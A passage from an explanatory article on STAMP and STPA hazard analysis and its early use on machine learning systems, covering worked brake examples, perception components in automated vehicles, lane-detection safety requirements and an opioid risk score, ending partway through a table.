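# Early uses of STAMP and STPA hazard analysis on machine learning systems

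## What STAMP and STPA are and how an analysis is done

STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, is a theory of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it for systems that rely heavily on software. In her account, accidents come from inadequate control over a whole system and can happen even when every part is working. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a procedure for applying the theory before anything goes wrong. A team maps who and what controls the system, then works out how each command could lead to harm. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. A handful of teams, mostly before 2023, also tried it on systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather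 than from a written specification. They analysed the perception systems of automated vehicles, a risk score for opioid patients, police face recognition and a text-to-image product.

Three texts describe most of the method. Leveson set out the theory in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, published in *Safety Science* in April 2004. MIT Press published her book *Engineering a Safer World* in 2012. In March 2018, Leveson and Thomas published the working instructions in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual of nearly 200 pages.

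### Safety and reliability

Engineers have traditionally analysed a system's safety by listing its components, estimating how likely each one is to fail, and combining the estimates into a figure for the whole system. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if no feedback loops connect them. Electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting those conditions, but software often doesn't. Software does not wear out or stop at random, and most of the losses it contributes to come from code that does what its developers intended in a situation they had not thought through.

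Reliability is therefore different from safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it is free of losses that people find unacceptable. A car radio that keeps cutting out is unreliable but harmless, and a reliable part can still be dangerous. Slides from 2018 hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show reliability problems and safety problems as overlapping sets, with the region labelled "unsafe but not unreliable" assigned to STPA.

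Safety in this view is an emergent property, one that appears only when the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas give a mild example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices all worked as designed, so they disabled the cars when the ferries moved, and tow trucks had to clear the decks.

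Leveson uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example in both the 2004 paper and the Handbook. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory appointed, reconstructs what probably happened. Each landing leg carried a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground, and the flight software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander would not tip over. When the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, the sensors gave a brief false signal. The software read the sensors 100 times a second, recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, and kept that record after the signal had gone. At 40 metres, a radar reading enabled the engine cut-off, and the software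 stopped the engines because it had already recorded a touchdown. The lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second. One more line of code, clearing the record at each reading, would have prevented the early shutdown, and the team for the next lander added it.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, though it had little doubt about this one.

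Leveson writes that the components "did not fail in terms of not satisfying their specified requirements". The board's account is less clear-cut. Engineers knew about the false signals, and JPL states that the flight software was required to ignore them, but the requirement did not describe them and the programmers did not allow for them. Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, told a committee of Congress that no software requirement existed to clear spurious signals before using the sensor data. The two statements are consistent if there was a general requirement but not this specific one. In that case, the software met the letter of its specification but the specification was deficient, which is close to what Leveson claims.

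A second detail in the report weakens her argument. After losing another Mars spacecraft that September, JPL had a team of more than 50 senior experts analyse the landing with a fault tree, a traditional diagram of the failures that could combine to cause a disaster. The tree included premature triggering of the touchdown sensor, but the experts did not pursue it because the contractor's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns. The fault tree therefore identified the event, though not the flaw in the code that would cause it, whereas Leveson and Thomas write that methods based on decomposition cannot identify causes of this kind. STAMP can account for the experts' decision, because it treats reviewers and managers as part of the system that has to keep the spacecraft safe. But the case is better evidence for analysing the whole organisation than for the claim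 that older methods cannot find such causes.

### The terms of an analysis

A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept. Losses include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission, leaked data and a ruined reputation. This broad definition later let analysts include harms such as an unfair denial of treatment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, where whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city. The release is the hazard because engineers can control it, unlike those outside conditions.

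The rest of the vocabulary comes from feedback control, the theory behind thermostats and autopilots. A *controller* is a person, organisation or machine that issues *control actions*, which are commands or decisions meant to influence a process. *Feedback* is the information the controller receives about their effect. The *process model* links feedback to control actions and is the controller's picture of the state of the process. In a person this is a mental model. Leveson notes that in conventional software it may be held in the variables the program uses to make decisions. A *control structure* is a diagram that joins these loops of control and feedback. Authority runs from top to bottom, so commands point down and feedback points up. A command arrow shows only that the command can be sent, and the recipient may not follow it.

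In STAMP, many accidents begin with a process model that does not match reality. When Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded during a restart in 2014, both operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had shown this for the original catalyst, but nobody repeated them after its composition changed. Leveson finds that the safety devices worked as designed until the pressure burst the vessels. Her control structure runs from the reactor up through the operators and plant management to the Dutch regulators, whose annual inspections mostly checked that the company had the right written procedures.

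### The four steps on an emergency brake

An automatic emergency brake is simple enough to illustrate the whole method. A radar at the front of the car measures the distance and closing speed to whatever is ahead, and a computer applies the brakes when a crash is imminent. Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) analysed such a brake for a driverless car in *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*. For an ordinary car with a driver, a simplified version of their hazards is enough.

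The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. Suppose the stakeholders name two losses: people die or are injured (L-1), and the car or other property is damaged (L-2). Two hazards can lead to either loss. In H-1, the car does not keep a minimum safe distance from an object ahead. In H-2, the car slows abruptly on a clear road, which may be fatal if a lorry is close behind, though it is harmless on an empty street. Brake failure is not listed as a hazard because it is one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who listed it as the hazard would stop looking for accidents in which the brakes work. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a first safety constraint, for example that the car must keep the minimum distance.

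In the second step, the team draws the control structure. Three boxes are enough here, with the driver at the top, the brake controller in the middle and the car at the bottom. The driver can switch the controller on or off, or brake the car directly. The controller has one control action, "brake". It receives distance, closing speed and wheel speed as feedback from the car, and it shows its status to the driver with a light. This drawing can already expose a fault. If the light doesn't indicate when dirt has blocked the radar, the driver can't know when to step in.

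The third step tests each control action against the four ways in which it can be unsafe. The table does this for "brake".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake when a stationary car is in the lane ahead, inside the braking threshold | H-1 |
| Given | The controller brakes while the road ahead is clear | H-2 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller brakes more than 0.26 seconds after an obstacle comes inside the threshold | H-1 |
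| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still closing on the obstacle, or holds them on after the obstacle has left the lane | H-1, H-2 |

The figure in the third row is calculated from the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 14 metres. If the threshold is 20 metres from the obstacle and the minimum safe distance is 2 metres, the car has just under 4 metres to spare, which it covers in about 0.26 seconds. If the brake command comes half a second late, the car has 12.5 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second.

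Each entry has to state the context, because "brake" is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. The context must be the real state of the world, not the controller's mistaken picture of it, which belongs to the next step. Braking too weakly counts under the second type, as a command given with the wrong value. The analyst ignores safeguards, so the first row stays in the table even though an alert driver might brake in time. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method. They also say that the four types are provably complete, but this does not guarantee that a team will think of every context in which a missing or mistimed command would be dangerous. The quality of an analysis depends heavily on how many of these contexts the team finds.

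The analyst reverses an unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller, in this case that it must start braking within 0.26 seconds at this speed. In the fourth step, the analyst asks how the controller could violate such a constraint and writes the answer as a loss scenario.

In one possible scenario for the first row of the table, the designers have the software discard radar echoes from anything stationary, because metal signs and bridges return strong echoes and a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable. The driver comes round a bend towards a broken-down car. The radar measures it correctly, but the filter discards the echo, so the process model holds the value "road clear" and no brake command follows, even though no component has failed. The resulting requirement might be that the controller must treat a stationary object in the car's path as an obstacle until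 feedback shows that the car can pass over or under it. Meeting that requirement could easily cause more braking on clear roads, so the team has to go back to the second row and check the effect on H-2. According to the Handbook, this kind of iteration is to be expected.

Another type of scenario covers correct commands that have no effect. For example, the controller brakes on time, but the car keeps sliding because the road is icy.

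The method also gives the least guidance on step four, so two competent teams could apparently produce different lists of scenarios. In *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger (2024) finds the Handbook's description of the step rather vague and offers a more detailed procedure. Sharma and colleagues drew up twelve scenarios for their brake, found that the causes began to repeat after three, and kept only the basic ones. They then built a table that pairs each part of the control loop with missing, inadequate, incorrect or delayed information, partly because they hoped to automate the work. Handbook co-author John Thomas later proposed a fixed structure for scenarios in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025). His aims include giving more guidance to newcomers who get stuck and providing a way to check for gaps.

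### FMEA and HAZOP

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts instead with the parts of the system. For each component or function, the analyst writes down how it could fail and what would follow, then scores the failure. The common version scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the fault in time. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. For the brake, one entry might be "dirt blocks the radar; the controller detects no obstacle". If severity is 9, occurrence 4 and detection 6, the risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 6 = 216, out of a possible 1,000. A warning light for a blocked radar might cut the detection score to 2 and the risk priority number to 72.

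This tells a team with a limited budget where to start, but it can hide differences in severity. A fault with severity 4 and occurrence 9 would also score 216, though it is a frequent nuisance and the blocked radar could kill someone. The broken-down car also has no natural line on the sheet, because neither the radar nor the filter has failed. An analyst could enter "does not brake for stationary cars" as a failure of the braking function, but the occurrence score would be hard to fill in because the flaw shows up every time the situation does, not at random. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, make the same complaint about a close relative of FMEA that adds a criticality rating. They say it misses interactions between components and the effects of several failures at once, and that its standards either exclude software or allow it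 only to a limited extent.

STPA has no equivalent of FMEA's risk priority number. Analysts can rank STPA's results by the losses they lead to, but the Handbook advises against debating which scenario is more likely, and a team may finish with a long list and little idea of what to fix first. Berger uses the FMEA number to sort the results.

Hazard and Operability studies (HAZOP) are common in the chemical industry. A team applies guide words such as "more", "less" or "late" to each function or flow in a design and asks what could cause each deviation and what its effects would be. Leveson rates HAZOP highly because it covers deviations as well as failures, but counts it among the older tools whose assumptions about causes are no longer complete.

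### What a learned component changes

The first three steps of STPA examine a controller from the outside, so an analyst can say that a missing brake command is dangerous without knowing how the controller chooses its commands. This is as true of a neural network as of a radar filter. The difficulty arises in step four, where the analyst looks for a flaw in the specified rules or a process model that no longer matches reality. In conventional software, both can be inspected. For example, an engineer can find a rule someone else wrote to discard stationary echoes, see why it is wrong and change it.

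A learned component has no such rule. Its developers supply examples and a measure of success, and training adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. No document specifies what counts as a car in the road, so no one can compare the behaviour with a specification or find a gap in the specification, as the JPL board did with the lander's software. The component has a process model in some sense, since it responds differently to different scenes, but the model is implicit in the weights, and there may be no variable labelled "road clear" for an engineer to read. If a camera and a trained network replaced the radar, the team could still write that the controller does not brake for a stationary car, but it could say much less about why. It could run tests and count the cars the network misses, which would give a failure rate, a measure of reliability.

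## Automated vehicles and machine perception

Teams that tried STPA on machines with learned components mostly chose vehicles, robots and ships. Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed this work in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with machine learning, "learning-enabled systems" or "robotics and autonomous systems", and selected 144 papers. They dropped papers that mentioned STPA only in passing, which left 59, then removed duplicates and papers that did not combine STPA and learning in their own method or case study. They analysed the remaining 31, which date from 2015 to 2023.

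Eleven of the 31 papers concern road vehicles, six concern robots and five concern ships. The other nine include work on drones and a smart television, and two papers that address no particular system. Seventeen changed STPA or combined it with another technique, such as fault trees, an extension for computer security or, in one 2023 paper, ChatGPT. All 31 produced safety requirements. Four also produced test cases, and another four a new system architecture.

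Only two of the 31 modelled how the system was developed as well as how it operates. For a learned component this is a large gap, because the reason a network goes wrong often lies in its training data or in choices its developers made. Qi and colleagues also found that none of the studies looked at anything smaller than a whole component, so a neural network appears as one box. (Their own extension, DeepSTPA, adds the stages of development and the layers of the network.)

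Machine learning hardly seems to matter in some of the papers. The search covered autonomous systems whether or not they used machine learning, and the final list includes an automatic crane trolley and a general software tool for carrying out STPA. The list also omits a 2022 study of machine perception that is closer to the survey's subject than most of the papers included. The count of 31 papers is a fair sign of interest in STPA among people who build autonomous machines, but it probably overstates how often anyone used the method to study machine learning.

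### What the vehicle studies produced

Three of the road-vehicle studies show how STPA can be useful without examining the internals of a machine learning model. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues (2017) used it to develop an architecture for fully automated vehicles. The control structure helps because a team can draw it, notice missing feedback and rearrange the parts before writing any code.

Sharma and colleagues (2019) analyzed an emergency brake, covering both attacks and accidents, and derived requirements and test cases. Khastgir and colleagues (2021), who included the Handbook's co-author John Thomas, used STPA to create test scenarios for automated driving systems.

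A tester can easily turn an unsafe control action into a test. "The controller does not brake when a stationary car is in the lane ahead" describes the traffic situation, and the matching constraint gives the criterion for passing. The tester only has to add details, such as a car travelling at 54 km/h, a broken-down vehicle just past a bend, and a requirement that braking start within 0.26 seconds. The test runs the same way whether the controller perceives the road through a radar filter or a trained network, but a pass is weaker evidence for the network. The filter ignores colour, whereas a network that stops for a white van may not stop for a grey one. The team therefore needs many variants of each scenario, and STPA gives little help in choosing them.

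### Perception as feedback

SAFECOMP's *Program* (2022) lists a talk by Acar Celik and colleagues on using STPA to obtain safety requirements for a learned perception component. It was scheduled for 9 September 2022, the last day of the computer-safety conference, which was held near Munich. The six authors came from the research institute fortiss and from Edge Case Research, Bosch, BMW and Continental, and included Abdulkhaleq, by then at Bosch. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems* (Zimmermann, 2022), a master's thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes their method in some detail. Zimmermann also tried STPA on a real driving system for the thesis.

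A perception component turns camera images or other sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with their positions. It fits awkwardly into STPA because the third step examines control actions, and the component's outputs, such as "pedestrian at 18 metres", are not control actions. Analysts therefore treat the component as a source of feedback in the control loop and consider its mistakes in step four, when they ask why a controller's process model might be wrong.

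According to Zimmermann, Acar Celik and colleagues considered two kinds of loss scenario especially relevant. In one, a component that contains a neural network gives the controller incorrect feedback. In the other, the feedback does not arrive when the controller needs it, for instance because it is late. Even correct detections could come too late for the emergency brake in the earlier example, which had 0.26 seconds to spare at 54 km/h. If its camera network processed ten images a second and reported an object only after detecting it in three consecutive images, the report would take between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, which could use up the whole margin.

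They fitted this analysis into two car-industry standards. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. ISO 21448, then a final draft, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction because the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough for the situation. *Missing no Interaction* describes an STPA of automated driving that similarly aimed to identify hazardous interactions in the absence of malfunctions.

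SOTIF suits perception because a network can overlook someone in the dark without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Acar Celik and colleagues saw gaps in both standards, since ISO 26262 gave no guidance on deep learning and the measures in ISO 21448 were not designed for it. They intended STPA to help fill these gaps. Each loss scenario that the analysts write down turns an unknown dangerous situation into a known one that engineers can address.

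The vocabularies of STPA and SOTIF overlap but don't quite match. In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (2025), Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues mapped terms between the two. The table applies their mapping to a car whose camera network misses a pedestrian.

| ISO 21448 | STPA | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Causal factor | The network learned from few images of people in dark clothes at night |
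| Triggering condition | Causal factor | The pedestrian wears a dark coat and the street is unlit |
| Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe control action | The car does not brake |
| Scenario condition | Context of the unsafe control action | The pedestrian is crossing inside the braking threshold |
| Hazard | Hazard | The car does not keep the minimum distance |
| Harm | Loss | The pedestrian is injured |

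The loss scenario connects these rows. The dark coat exposes a weakness in the network, the network reports nothing ahead, the controller's process model holds the value "road clear", and the controller issues no brake command. Acar Celik and colleagues also classified the reasons why a network's output can be wrong. Insufficiencies like the one in the table fall under ISO 21448, while ordinary programming errors in the software that runs the network fall under ISO 26262.

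ISO 21448 suggests STPA as a suitable method, but Ahlbrecht and colleagues report some doubts about how well the two fit together. One group of critics finds that STPA needs more guidance and a more detailed control structure to cover the causes of risk in perception. Another objection is that "hazardous behaviour" often refers to what the whole vehicle does on the road, whereas an unsafe control action may be a message between two computers inside it. STPA also has no systematic way to specify operating conditions. This is a serious problem for a camera, because an analyst who forgets to list darkness as a condition will miss the scenario in the table. The standard's definition of harm is also narrower than STPA's definition of loss, because it covers only physical injury.

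ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, has since joined the other two standards. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) nevertheless argues for a SOTIF analysis even of AI components rated "QM", a label in ISO 26262 for parts that need only ordinary quality management. It draws on examples from perception, where a component can be rated low-risk for malfunctions and still be dangerous when it works as built.

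### From a scenario to a number

Zimmermann describes a method for turning a scenario into a metric that a machine learning engineer can use. The analyst writes the safety constraint that the scenario violates, identifies the concern about the neural network that could lead to the violation, and then chooses a metric for that concern. In Zimmermann's example about following another car, the constraint is that the network must reliably recognise the vehicle ahead in bad weather. The concern is brittleness, the tendency of a network to fail when its input changes slightly, and the metric is some measure of robustness.

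For the pedestrian, the constraint might be that the network detects people crossing unlit streets in time for the car to stop. A performance requirement would then set a minimum detection rate for pedestrians in low light, and a data requirement would set a minimum number and variety of night-time pedestrians in the training set. A third requirement would apply to the controller rather than the network, and would forbid it to treat the road as clear based on the camera while the radar detects an obstacle. STPA leads naturally to requirements of this third kind because they concern the control loop, and they are probably the easiest to check.

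Each requirement also needs an acceptance criterion. Acar Celik and colleagues suggest, for example, a minimum length for an endurance run and a maximum number of failures of each type. If a network misses a proportion *p* of pedestrians, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. A team therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. If the scenario concerns darkness, all of these encounters must take place in the dark.

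Thirty thousand images provide much less evidence than thirty thousand independent encounters, because successive images of one person look almost the same, and a network that misses the person in one image will probably miss them in the next.

This brings the analysis back to reliability. STPA is still useful because the team can use it to identify which failures to count and under what conditions. A network that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians overall might miss mostly distant people on pavements or mostly people crossing in front of the car at night.

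Zimmermann likes that the approach stays close to standards manufacturers already use, but calls it very theoretical because someone still has to put the chosen metrics into practice in a separate step.

### Openpilot

Zimmermann's own analysis of Openpilot shows how hard it is to reach a useful scenario. Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI that runs on a separate device connected to the car. One neural network uses camera images to predict the car's path, the lane lines and the vehicles ahead. Another tracks the driver's head and eyes so the system can sound an alarm if the driver stops paying attention. The driver has to be ready to take over at any moment.

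The analysis contains four losses, eight hazards, thirty unsafe control actions and nineteen loss scenarios. One hazard is that openpilot has no GPS signal, which the Handbook would treat as a cause. The first seven scenarios are broken parts, such as a dead circuit board or a faulty cable. The other twelve concern the alarm and the planned acceleration and steering, and most restate an unsafe control action along with its consequences. In one, the driver is inattentive, no alarm sounds, and the car comes too close to something. When these twelve scenarios give a cause, it is a delay or a defective cable. None explains why a network might misjudge a face or a road. The control structure includes the module that runs the road-reading network, and Zimmermann lists it as a controller, but the analysis lists no unsafe control actions for it.

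Zimmermann concludes that STPA finds the obvious, generic weaknesses of neural networks and cannot adequately cover the errors that may occur inside them. The thesis lists six difficulties:

- A network's behaviour can change over time, which needs separate treatment.
- Nobody can estimate how often a scenario will occur without data on the network's accuracy.
- The analysis may have to go down to the level of code, because single variables or data streams can decide the outcome.
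- The training determines which errors are possible.
- There are so many potential scenarios that any list is likely to be incomplete.
- It is hard to turn individual scenarios into constraints that cover everything the network has to do.

The difficulties with likelihood and incomplete lists apply to STPA on any complicated system, but the point about training is specific to machine learning. It also fits the survey's finding that almost nobody had included development in the control structure. However, this was one student's work over six months, and a team that included people who had trained the networks would presumably have produced better scenarios.

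As one remedy, Zimmermann discusses using the scenarios to design monitors that watch the system while it runs. The idea comes from Gautham and colleagues, who presented it at the same 2022 conference as Acar Celik's team. Gautham's group breaks each cause into a variable, an assumption about its value and the condition under which violating the assumption is dangerous. A monitor checks the assumption, and if the assumption fails, the system replaces the unsafe command with a safe one. Zimmermann's example is a car that is moving while its reported speed is 0 km/h.

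A monitor avoids the need to explain the network, but it works only if another signal contradicts the error. If the camera network wrongly reports an empty road, a monitor with no second sensor has nothing to check the report against, and the report is plausible because empty roads are common.

### The HAZOP alternative

Because it is difficult to say what is wrong with a perception component, others started from the component's output. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted HAZOP, a guide-word method from the chemical industry. They knew of no established hazard analysis for complete perception systems based on machine learning. HAZOP had already been extended from the flow of liquids through pipes to the flow of data through computers, and they thought it could be extended again to perception.

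Molloy and McDermid start from a position close to Leveson's. A perception system maintains a "world model" that the rest of the vehicle uses to make decisions. The decision-making software has to treat this model as true because it has no other source to check it against, so a correct algorithm can still do something dangerous if the model is wrong. They use the term "hazardous internal system state" for a world model, or a model of the vehicle's own condition, that differs significantly from reality. They specify "significantly" because every model lags a little behind the world and every sensor has limited resolution. In STAMP, such a state would be a controller's mistaken process model.

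In the simplest form of their analysis, the analyst checks whether each function could be missing when needed, present when not needed, or wrong. At the level of the whole vehicle, a missing brake command might let a parked car roll down a slope. Unneeded braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the analyst limits how often the perception system may report an obstacle that is not there. The same checks can be applied to the world model's list of pedestrians, which could omit a real person, include someone who does not exist, or put a real person in the wrong place.

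Applying HAZOP guide words to the perception output is quicker than working back from the brake command, and it makes a type of error harder to overlook because the guide words cover the output systematically. It doesn't show which errors matter, since a pedestrian missing from the far pavement and one missing from in front of the bumper count as the same deviation. Molloy and McDermid assume that someone has already identified the vehicle-level hazards, and they use HAZOP to look for causes in the sensing. Their method could therefore follow STPA's first three steps as easily as replace the fourth. Sharma and colleagues had already partly done this, since the headings in their table of causes look a lot like guide words.

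Molloy and McDermid also say more than the STPA studies do about why a trained model errs. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty. The model may fit its task imperfectly even under good conditions, the input may be poor (for example, because of glare or a dirty lens), or the vehicle may be somewhere the model was never meant to work. These give an analyst at least some possible causes to add where Zimmermann's scenarios stop.

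One of their own examples shows what a perception-only analysis leaves out. A Peugeot 508 with its driver assistance switched on left a motorway and ran onto the verge while its driver sat in the back seat. A water bottle applied a small turning force to the steering wheel in place of the driver's hands. An analyst applying HAZOP to the camera would ask why the system lost the lane. A control structure would also include the driver and the steering-wheel sensor, whose feedback can be false, so the analyst would have a reason to ask how the car detects that someone is at the wheel. Zimmermann's openpilot analysis has gaps, but it does list an inattentive driver as a hazard.

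Molloy and McDermid mention that manufacturers' remote software updates further complicate both methods, because a car's behaviour may change overnight. If an update includes a retrained network, the analysis describes a component that is no longer in the car.

### Requirements for perception components

Hazards found by any method must be turned into requirements that a machine learning team can meet. *The Missing Link* (2022) describes a gap between safety cases for automated driving, which state requirements for the whole vehicle, and safety cases for learned components, which deal with the component's performance. The paper offers a generic template for the argument that should connect them. The requirements can also come from methods other than STPA. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency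 brake, using requirements from a conventional hazard and risk analysis.

Part of the trouble is that nobody can fully specify what the component should recognise. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of the research from the University of York, cites "pedestrian" as a concept that is hard to specify. In practice, the people who label the training images define the concept, and they are not consistent. In one experiment cited in the survey, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave only 81 per cent of the pages the same label both times. The survey favours partial specification, in which engineers write down what they can, for example that a pedestrian has a body whose parts move in certain ways, and use monitoring to cover some of the rest.

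*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, published in October 2025 by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues at York, traces one hazard, an unintended departure from the lane, down to numerical requirements for a trained model. In its worked example, a network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

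| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car stays inside the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in the estimated position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row, and the tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | The limits above become limits on false detections, missed markings and runs of images without a detection |
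| Trained model | Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910 and precision is above 0.995 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Recall is the share of real markings that it detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real markings.

The form of these requirements is clearly better than what a conventional template would give. Shahbeigi and colleagues compare them with a conventional requirement that the detector output the positions of lane markings whenever they are visible, which no trained network can guarantee. Their format has separate fields for the operating context, the metric, the threshold, the number of images to which it applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence in the claim. The number of images is particularly useful because missing the markings for a second and a half can put the car off the road, while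 a single miss does little harm.

The numbers are less convincing, although the team left the full derivations for a later paper. The model's accuracy must be at least 0.889, so it may be wrong in up to 11.1 per cent of cases. Yet the same derivation gives a limit of 2.7 per cent for false detections and missed markings together, which requires an accuracy of 0.973. The team explains the lower figure as a balance between the stricter limit, other safeguards in the design and test results, but does not show how it got 0.889 from these. The 2.7 per cent is also hard to reproduce. The team says it comes from a model in which the probability of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each image and stays below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 143 images. On the obvious reading, the probability would grow about 1,070-fold over those images, so it would have to start far below 0.027.

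Another step seems to assume that successive images are independent. The component may go no more than about 94 images without a detection, and the team concludes from this that the share of images without one must be at most 0.798. That figure comes from requiring 0.798⁹⁴ to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, a calculation that holds only if a failure in one image doesn't make a failure in the next more likely. But 94 images in 0.94 seconds is 100 images a second, and at that rate the car moves only 31 centimetres between images. If worn paint hides the marking in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. The team accepts elsewhere in the paper that failures persist in this way, so a bound that ignores it is too lenient. The paper also requires the mean squared error of the model's position estimate to be below 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A value of 0.66 would correspond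 to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

Engineers could correct all of these figures, and they can find the mistakes only because the team recorded which requirement each number came from. The case also covers a narrow task, in which the car drives at constant speed and never overtakes. To extend it, the team proposes dividing the system's operating conditions into smaller sets, such as sun or rain, and adding performance requirements for each until the sets cover every condition relevant to the network. Safety experts and machine learning engineers would have to agree on which conditions matter. For lane detection, road surface probably does, while air temperature may not. The team leaves requirements on the training data, such as how many worn markings or wet roads it should contain, for future work.

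## An opioid risk score and police face recognition

The vehicle studies used STPA mainly to prevent crashes, but the losses it analyzes can also include an unfair refusal of treatment or a wrongful arrest. In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues used STPA this way on the risk scores that US doctors see before they prescribe opioids. Three months later, they added a second case, police face recognition, in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023).

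STPA had already been used in medicine. Antoine (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Hazard Analysis (STPA) applied to the risk review of complex systems*, used it on an experimental machine in Switzerland, with no learned parts, that treats tumours with a proton beam. Antoine compared the results with an existing safety assessment, but wrote that stronger evidence would need a more formal comparison.

### Two weeks on the opioid score

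US states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programmes, of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. Doctors and pharmacists look up a patient before prescribing or dispensing, and in many states the software shows them a risk score. In an informal search, Jatho and colleagues confirmed that 27 of 51 programmes (the states and the District of Columbia) relied on a score based on machine learning.

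Many of these programmes use NarxCare, a product of Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss. It shows simple scores that summarise a patient's prescriptions and, where the state has chosen it, a learned Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999. At least eight states had signed up for the learned score when WIRED published *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021), so the count of 27 may include some that use only the simple scores.

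A team of five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert spent two weeks on the analysis. They had no access to a real score or its data and worked from state manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal requirements, training documents and published attempts to rebuild such models. They call the system they analysed "notional". The team named doctors, pharmacists and patients as the main stakeholders but included none of them. In the follow-up, Jatho and colleagues write that the team's expertise limits an STPA much more than it limits a conventional analysis, but they consider their own teams adequate.

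They began with about 30 losses and grouped them into five:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- unequal benefits or harms
- social or economic injury
- damage to the quality of healthcare
- coerced criminality or unsafe treatment

They then listed ten hazards, such as over-prescribing, under-prescribing and doctors abandoning patients. A few, including biased data and "excessive false positives", are closer to causes in the Handbook's terms.

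The control structure has seven main loops, and the team analysed the two it found most interesting. One covers patient care, and the other covers decisions about data during development, with the developers as the controller. For the development loop, the team defined the fourth type of unsafe control action by quantity instead of duration. The team found 13 unsafe control actions, four in the patient-care loop and nine in the development loop.

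All four in the patient-care loop concern a score that is missing, given, too low or too high. A doctor's refusal to prescribe and a pharmacist's refusal to dispense have no rows of their own, though these are the decisions that would deprive a patient of treatment. A full analysis would presumably find many more than 13.

### From loss to requirement

Jatho and colleagues identify each unsafe control action only by the numbers of the hazards it can cause. They say that scenarios and requirements follow from these, but do not write them out. The table shows two of the 13 unsafe control actions with those steps filled in. The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions are the team's, and the last two rows are illustrations added here.

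| Step | Patient care | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A patient has untreated pain | A patient dies |
| Hazard | The doctor under-prescribes or abandons the patient | The patient gives up on the medical system |
| Unsafe control action | The software gives a score that is too high | The developers choose an objective that does not match the programme's purpose |
| Loss scenario | The software counts drugs prescribed for the patient's dogs | The score measures signs of illegal dealing, doctors turn away patients with high scores, and one of them buys opioids on the street |
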